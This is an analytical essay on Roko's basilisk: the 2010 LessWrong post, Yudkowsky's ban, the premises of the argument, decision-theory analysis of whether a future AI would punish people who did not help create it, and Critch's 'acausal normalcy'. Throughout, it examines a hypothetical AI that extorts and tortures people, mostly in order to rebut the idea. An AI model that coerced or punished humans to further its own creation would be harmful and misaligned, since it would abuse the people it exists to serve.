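A LessWrong user called Roko posted the argument on 23 July 2010, under the title "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". He later deleted everything he had written on the site, but the post survives in copies and quotations. RationalWiki, a website hostile to LessWrong, describes the post in detail in its article *Roko's basilisk*.

Roko was writing about people who felt they should give all they could to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. Yudkowsky's institute, which later became MIRI, hoped for an AI that would act on humanity's idealised, combined preferences. Roko feared that such an AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks but hadn't given their entire disposable income. He added that people who worried about this would be even more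 likely to be punished.

Roko's "trick" was a way out that relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If that interpretation is true and you buy a lottery ticket, you win in some quantum branch. If you have firmly resolved to give your winnings to AI research, somebody very like you then makes an enormous donation, which Roko thought would fulfil your side of the bargain. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure". According to RationalWiki, the scheme also involved acausal trade with unfriendly AIs in other branches.

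The quantum branches therefore belong to the escape, not to the threat, which comes from an AI in the reader's own future. The escape isn't very convincing either. Suppose a $1 ticket has one chance in 10 million of winning $5 million. Averaged over the branches, it raises 50 cents for research, half as much as giving the dollar directly. In almost every branch, the AI would find somebody who had given nothing. It would spare her only if it judged her by her policy, and she would have the same policy if there were no other branches. (The draw, or her choice of numbers, would also have to depend on a quantum event. Otherwise she might lose in nearly all of them.)

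Yudkowsky replied angrily, partly in capitals, and within four hours deleted the post and its comments and banned the topic. He wrote in his notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". The ban lasted until October 2015.

Several false stories spread during the ban. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, which Rob Bensinger posted when the ban ended, corrects the popular story that Roko was trying to frighten people into donating. Roko did not want anyone to build an AI that could use such threats. A commenter said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, and Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

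Another legend is that LessWrong's users generally believed the argument. Bensinger says they promptly rejected it. According to RationalWiki, some commenters thought reading the post had put them in greater danger, but the thread also contained extensive refutations. Both accounts are consistent with many readers being sceptical and a few being frightened.

The idea distressed some readers, though the extent of the distress is unclear. Roko mentioned somebody at the institute who had nightmares about it, and he later wished he had never learned about the ideas that led him to it. RationalWiki's editors received emails from worried readers. In a 2016 survey of people connected with LessWrong, 142 of 1,606 respondents (8.8%) said they had felt anxious about the basilisk, and another 189 (11.8%) said they had, but only because they worried about everything. Respondents chose to take part, and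 the question covered any anxiety at any time, so we can't infer from the figures how many believed the argument or suffered badly. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) reports that LessWrong's moderators still heard from a worried new user about once a month.

### Six premises

Roko's argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. A future AI would want people to have built it sooner.
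2. It could model a past reader, or at least find out what she had read and done.
3. She could model the AI well enough for its policy to influence her.
4. It would punish her, although by then it would gain nothing by doing so.
5. She would give in to the threat.
6. She would be safe if she had never come across the idea.

Roko later put the probability of harm at about 1 in 500. That figure requires the six premises to have an average probability of about 35%, when each is judged assuming the earlier ones are true, but some of them are far less likely than that.

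About 150,000 people die every day, so an AI that could prevent most deaths might consider even a short delay in its creation terrible. But a benevolent AI would also care about the people it was torturing. Yudkowsky put the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for this reason at about zero, and said that if he expected it of some design, he would build a different AI. That is a good answer to Roko's own version, but it doesn't cover an AI that cares only about paperclips, which might also want to exist sooner and wouldn't care about the people it tortured.

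Either kind of AI might gain very little by frightening one person. The novelist Charles Stross points out that if an AI develops by repeatedly improving itself, people alive today will only indirectly help create the final version. He compares punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee what her descendants would do.

The second premise is easier to satisfy if the reader is still alive when the AI appears, because the AI can consult records of what she read and gave. If she is dead, the AI has to build a copy of her, and RationalWiki objects that the information it would need will have disappeared. The article adds that the threat is meaningless to anyone who doesn't think of a copy as herself. This goes a little too far, since such a reader might still pity the copy.

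### Can the reader predict the AI?

The third premise is by far the weakest. The reader acts before the AI does, so she has to predict what it will do, just as the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker has to predict what the hitchhiker will do. But the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy, whereas the reader has never met the AI, can't read its code and doesn't know who will build it or what it will want.

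A reader who imagines an AI that tortures people is drawing on a story she has read, and she would imagine the same AI even if the real one were never going to hurt anyone. Her fear doesn't depend on the real AI's policy, so *d*, the dependence between the two, is 0. In 2014, Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried.

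This reply concerns what people know. It doesn't assume that FDT is true, and it works whichever theory the AI follows. It also uses FDT's own condition that one party's choice must depend on the other's reasoning.

### Would it carry out the punishment?

Many people's first objection is that the AI would have no reason to punish anyone, because by then the reader has either helped or she hasn't. Under CDT this is decisive. It is also decisive under EDT, since the AI already knows what she did and punishing her would give it no further evidence about that. It is not decisive under FDT. An FDT agent pays the driver after the rescue, and for the same reason it might carry out a threat after the threat has failed. The objection therefore depends on the AI's decision theory:

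| The AI's theory | The reader can predict its policy | The reader can't predict its policy |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | No punishment | No punishment |
| EDT | No punishment | No punishment |
| FDT | Possible, if enough readers would give in | No punishment |

(The table assumes that the AI cares only about having existed sooner and has no later threats to make believable.)

Yudkowsky has a better version of the objection. The AI would most like people to fear a punishment that it never has to inflict, so it has a reason to bluff unless they can tell the difference. To put invented numbers on this, suppose a reader's full support is worth 100 to the AI, punishing a reader costs it 1, and 5% of readers give in. If none of them would have given in to a bluff, a policy of punishing the rest is worth

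0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 1 = 4.05

per reader. But if 4.9% would have given in to a bluff anyway, real punishment wins over only 0.1% of readers, and compared with bluffing it is worth

0.001 × 100 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.85

If punishment reduced the AI's payoff by only 0.01, however, even that small difference would make punishing worthwhile, with a net gain of about 0.09. The objection that torture would waste resources is therefore not enough, because a superintelligence may have resources to spare. The reader is safe because, as far as anyone can tell, she can't distinguish a punisher from a bluffer at all.

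One later defender of the basilisk suggested that an AI initially following CDT might notice the advantages of TDT and switch. It would have a causal reason to switch, because doing so could influence people who might predict its behavior in the future. But the reader made her decision long before, and under CDT no change the AI makes to itself can influence that decision.

A different version of the threat needs no acausal reasoning. People could build an AI that punishes everyone who didn't help, much as a rebel army might promise to punish villages that stay neutral. If they announced the plan, readers would have an ordinary reason to be afraid, and publicity would make the threat more effective. But the threat would come from living people, and others could try to stop them.

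### Would the reader give in?

The AI gains nothing by threatening a reader if it can foresee that she will refuse. Yudkowsky said this in his first reply to Roko, calling it an "obvious equilibrium" to accept every beneficial acausal trade and ignore acausal blackmail. He also admitted that nobody could yet prove it formally. As with other threats between agents who can predict each other, it isn't clear which agent should adapt its policy to the other's.

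This reply works even if the reader doesn't follow FDT. FDT gives her one reason to refuse, but she might also refuse out of pride or lack of money, or simply forget.

A follower of CDT is more vulnerable to the threat. The AI is in her future, so her donation could causally affect how it treats her, just as paying the mechanical blackmailer stops his program. If she were sure the AI would otherwise punish her, and the punishment were bad enough, she would donate. David Auerbach claimed in a 2014 *Slate* article that the basilisk threatens only people who accept the theories behind it, but for the reader this seems backwards. The argument requires the AI to follow an unusual decision theory, and a reader who shares that theory is the one with a principled reason to refuse.

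The sixth premise is that reading the post exposes the reader to punishment. As Roko worded it, the AI would punish donors who knew about existential risks. Most LessWrong readers already knew about them, so they would have been targets before he posted, although he thought that worrying about punishment made matters worse. The post could endanger someone who knew nothing about the subject only by giving her a sufficiently good model of the AI, and a few paragraphs about what an AI might do can't give her one. Reading it also wouldn't endanger her if she would refuse to comply whatever she read.

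### Threats that point the other way

For every AI that punishes people who didn't help it, one can imagine another that punishes those who did. RationalWiki gives the example of the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which hates humanity for creating it. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the original discussion, and Roko accepted it in 2020, when he compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager. Some people do fear being punished for helping. A blogger whom the *New York Times* quoted in 2025 had come to believe that unfriendly AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world.

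In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler treats thought experiments like the basilisk as "implicit religion", meaning commitments that take a religious form without belonging to a church.

This reply doesn't depend on FDT either, but it is weaker than it looks. Let *q* be the probability of an AI that punishes people who don't help and *r* the probability of one that punishes people who do. If each punishment is as bad as losing *H*, giving changes the reader's expected loss from punishment by (*r* − *q*) × *H*. When *q* and *r* are equal, the threats cancel out and she may as well keep her money. But if *q* is larger by one in a billion, and *H* is a trillion times the size of her donation, giving reduces her expected loss by a thousand times what she donates. For someone who lets tiny probabilities of enormous harms govern her life, the threats therefore cancel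 out only if the two probabilities are exactly equal, and nothing guarantees that they are.

A defender on LessWrong argued that the balance fails because more people have heard of Roko's AI than of its rivals, so more of them might respond to its threats. If so, publicity could make one hypothetical agent more dangerous than another. But knowing the story doesn't help anyone predict a real AI, and many people will have heard the story together with the reasons for rejecting it.

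The AI might also suspect that it is in a simulation testing how it treats people. It would then have a causal reason to leave them alone, like the AI that spares humanity in the hope of getting ten planets.

### The case for the ban

In 2010 Yudkowsky said he had banned the topic because he wanted to spare readers nightmares and didn't want anybody to give distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail by thinking about them in enough detail. In 2014 he explained that he had never believed Roko's version but had feared that some unknown variant might work. Since he thought the idea could not benefit anyone, he saw no reason to expose people to it, however unlikely the argument was to be right.

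He sounded more alarmed than this at the time. He wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive "to do extremely evil things". But he also doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about such blackmailers knew the necessary details, and he wasn't sure he knew them himself. Those doubts fit the later explanation reasonably well.

Even a slight chance of harm is a reason to keep quiet about an idea that can't help anyone. But Roko's post could have been useful, because he thought he had found a flaw in the kind of AI that Yudkowsky's institute hoped to see, and the institute needed to know about any flaws. According to RationalWiki, he was an intern there at the time, so he could have told the institute privately. The chance of harm was therefore a reason not to post the idea publicly, even though it was a poor reason for refusing to discuss it.

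Any protection the ban offered would have worked by ordinary causation. With fewer people reading about the basilisk, fewer would have nightmares, and fewer could become targets if some variant turned out to work.

The ban probably led more people to read about the idea. Readers could tell from the angry reply and the deletion that the site's founder took something about the post seriously, but those who couldn't read it had to guess what. RationalWiki was the main source of information about the idea for years. Moderators periodically removed later discussions, which consisted largely of counterarguments, so the most frightened readers had trouble finding reassurance. A friend of Roko's, whose research had inspired part of the post, thought the idea would do most readers more harm than good. He still considered the deletion a mistake because it had led more people to read and think about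 the idea.

Nobody can rerun 2010 without the ban, so these are judgements rather than measurements. A commenter on Bensinger's post adds that people hear only about censorship that fails. On Reddit, for example, a program removed every post about Tesla from a popular technology forum for over a year before anyone noticed. The basilisk is good evidence against loudly deleting something after many people have seen it, but poor evidence about quiet removal or persuading an author not to post.

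Bensinger thinks Yudkowsky's response was wrong whether or not the argument could have become dangerous. If somebody might have been able to repair it, Yudkowsky shouldn't have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public. If nobody could, continuing the ban was a bad way to teach people to be careful with information that really is dangerous.

The ban also led one user to threaten that whenever he saw LessWrong censor a post, he would do something to make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely, such as emailing bloggers who might help bring about a harmful regulation. Yudkowsky didn't give in. Unlike the basilisk, this user already existed, had stated his terms and could see whether anyone met them.

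Open discussion hasn't ended the worry either. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* describes how new users would explain their fears, receive a rebuttal, and then ask about a special case the rebuttal had missed. Yudkowsky's fear of unknown variants follows the same pattern. Refuting cases one at a time can't reassure someone who is afraid of the next one, so a useful answer has to cover cases nobody has thought of. The argument that comes closest is that nobody has a real model of the AI, since inventing a new scenario doesn't supply one.

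### Critch's "acausal normalcy"

Critch, who proved that programs with limited resources can cooperate by reading each other's code, writes in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) that he believes no powerful information hazards about acausal trade survive "clear and circumspect reasoning". Several people had told him that the subject had harmed the mental health of people they knew. He blames this on dwelling on the worst possible trades, which he considers a bad way to find good ones.

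Critch thinks that stories like the basilisk give too much importance to simulation and to deals between two parties. Civilisations that can't communicate could reason about each other more cheaply by writing arguments or proofs. He cites Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem. If □*x* means "*x* is provable", the lemma says that a system that can prove

□(□*x* → *x*) → *x*

can also prove *x*, and the proof takes only six lines. Let *x* be "everyone follows this norm". If everyone will follow the norm once they can prove that its being provable would be enough to make it hold, then they will follow it.

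He also argues that producing things many civilisations value is more efficient than bargaining with one of them, and that civilisations could agree on general norms and refuse to trade with those who break them. He expects these norms to resemble familiar human ones, especially respect for boundaries, which means not entering another's home, body or territory without consent. One of his examples applies directly to publishing: if someone lets you influence her beliefs, you should give her beliefs that are true and helpful.

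This makes the basilisk look less typical of acausal reasoning, but it doesn't prove that every such threat must fail. Critch's theorems show how programs can cooperate, but they don't rule out extortion. His argument even weakens the common objection that a human can't simulate a superintelligence, which matters less if a short proof can replace a simulation. However, FairBot's proofs start from its opponent's code, and nobody has the code of an AI that doesn't exist.

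A reviewer of Critch's *Acausal normalcy* agrees that abstract reasoning is more practical than simulation, but doubts that the resulting norms would be so reassuring. For example, most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for reasons we don't know, and we could be breaking a norm against spirals without realising it. A very powerful agent has less to fear from others and so less reason to be nice to them. Other civilisations might also consider humans too primitive to count, or think we have already forfeited our claim to kindness by how we treat animals. The reviewer also isn't convinced that proofs are the right model, because searching for them is impractical and the results haven't been extended far beyond simple games. Critch doesn't expect an AI to discover these norms and obey them automatically, and says they don't solve the problem of making AI safe.
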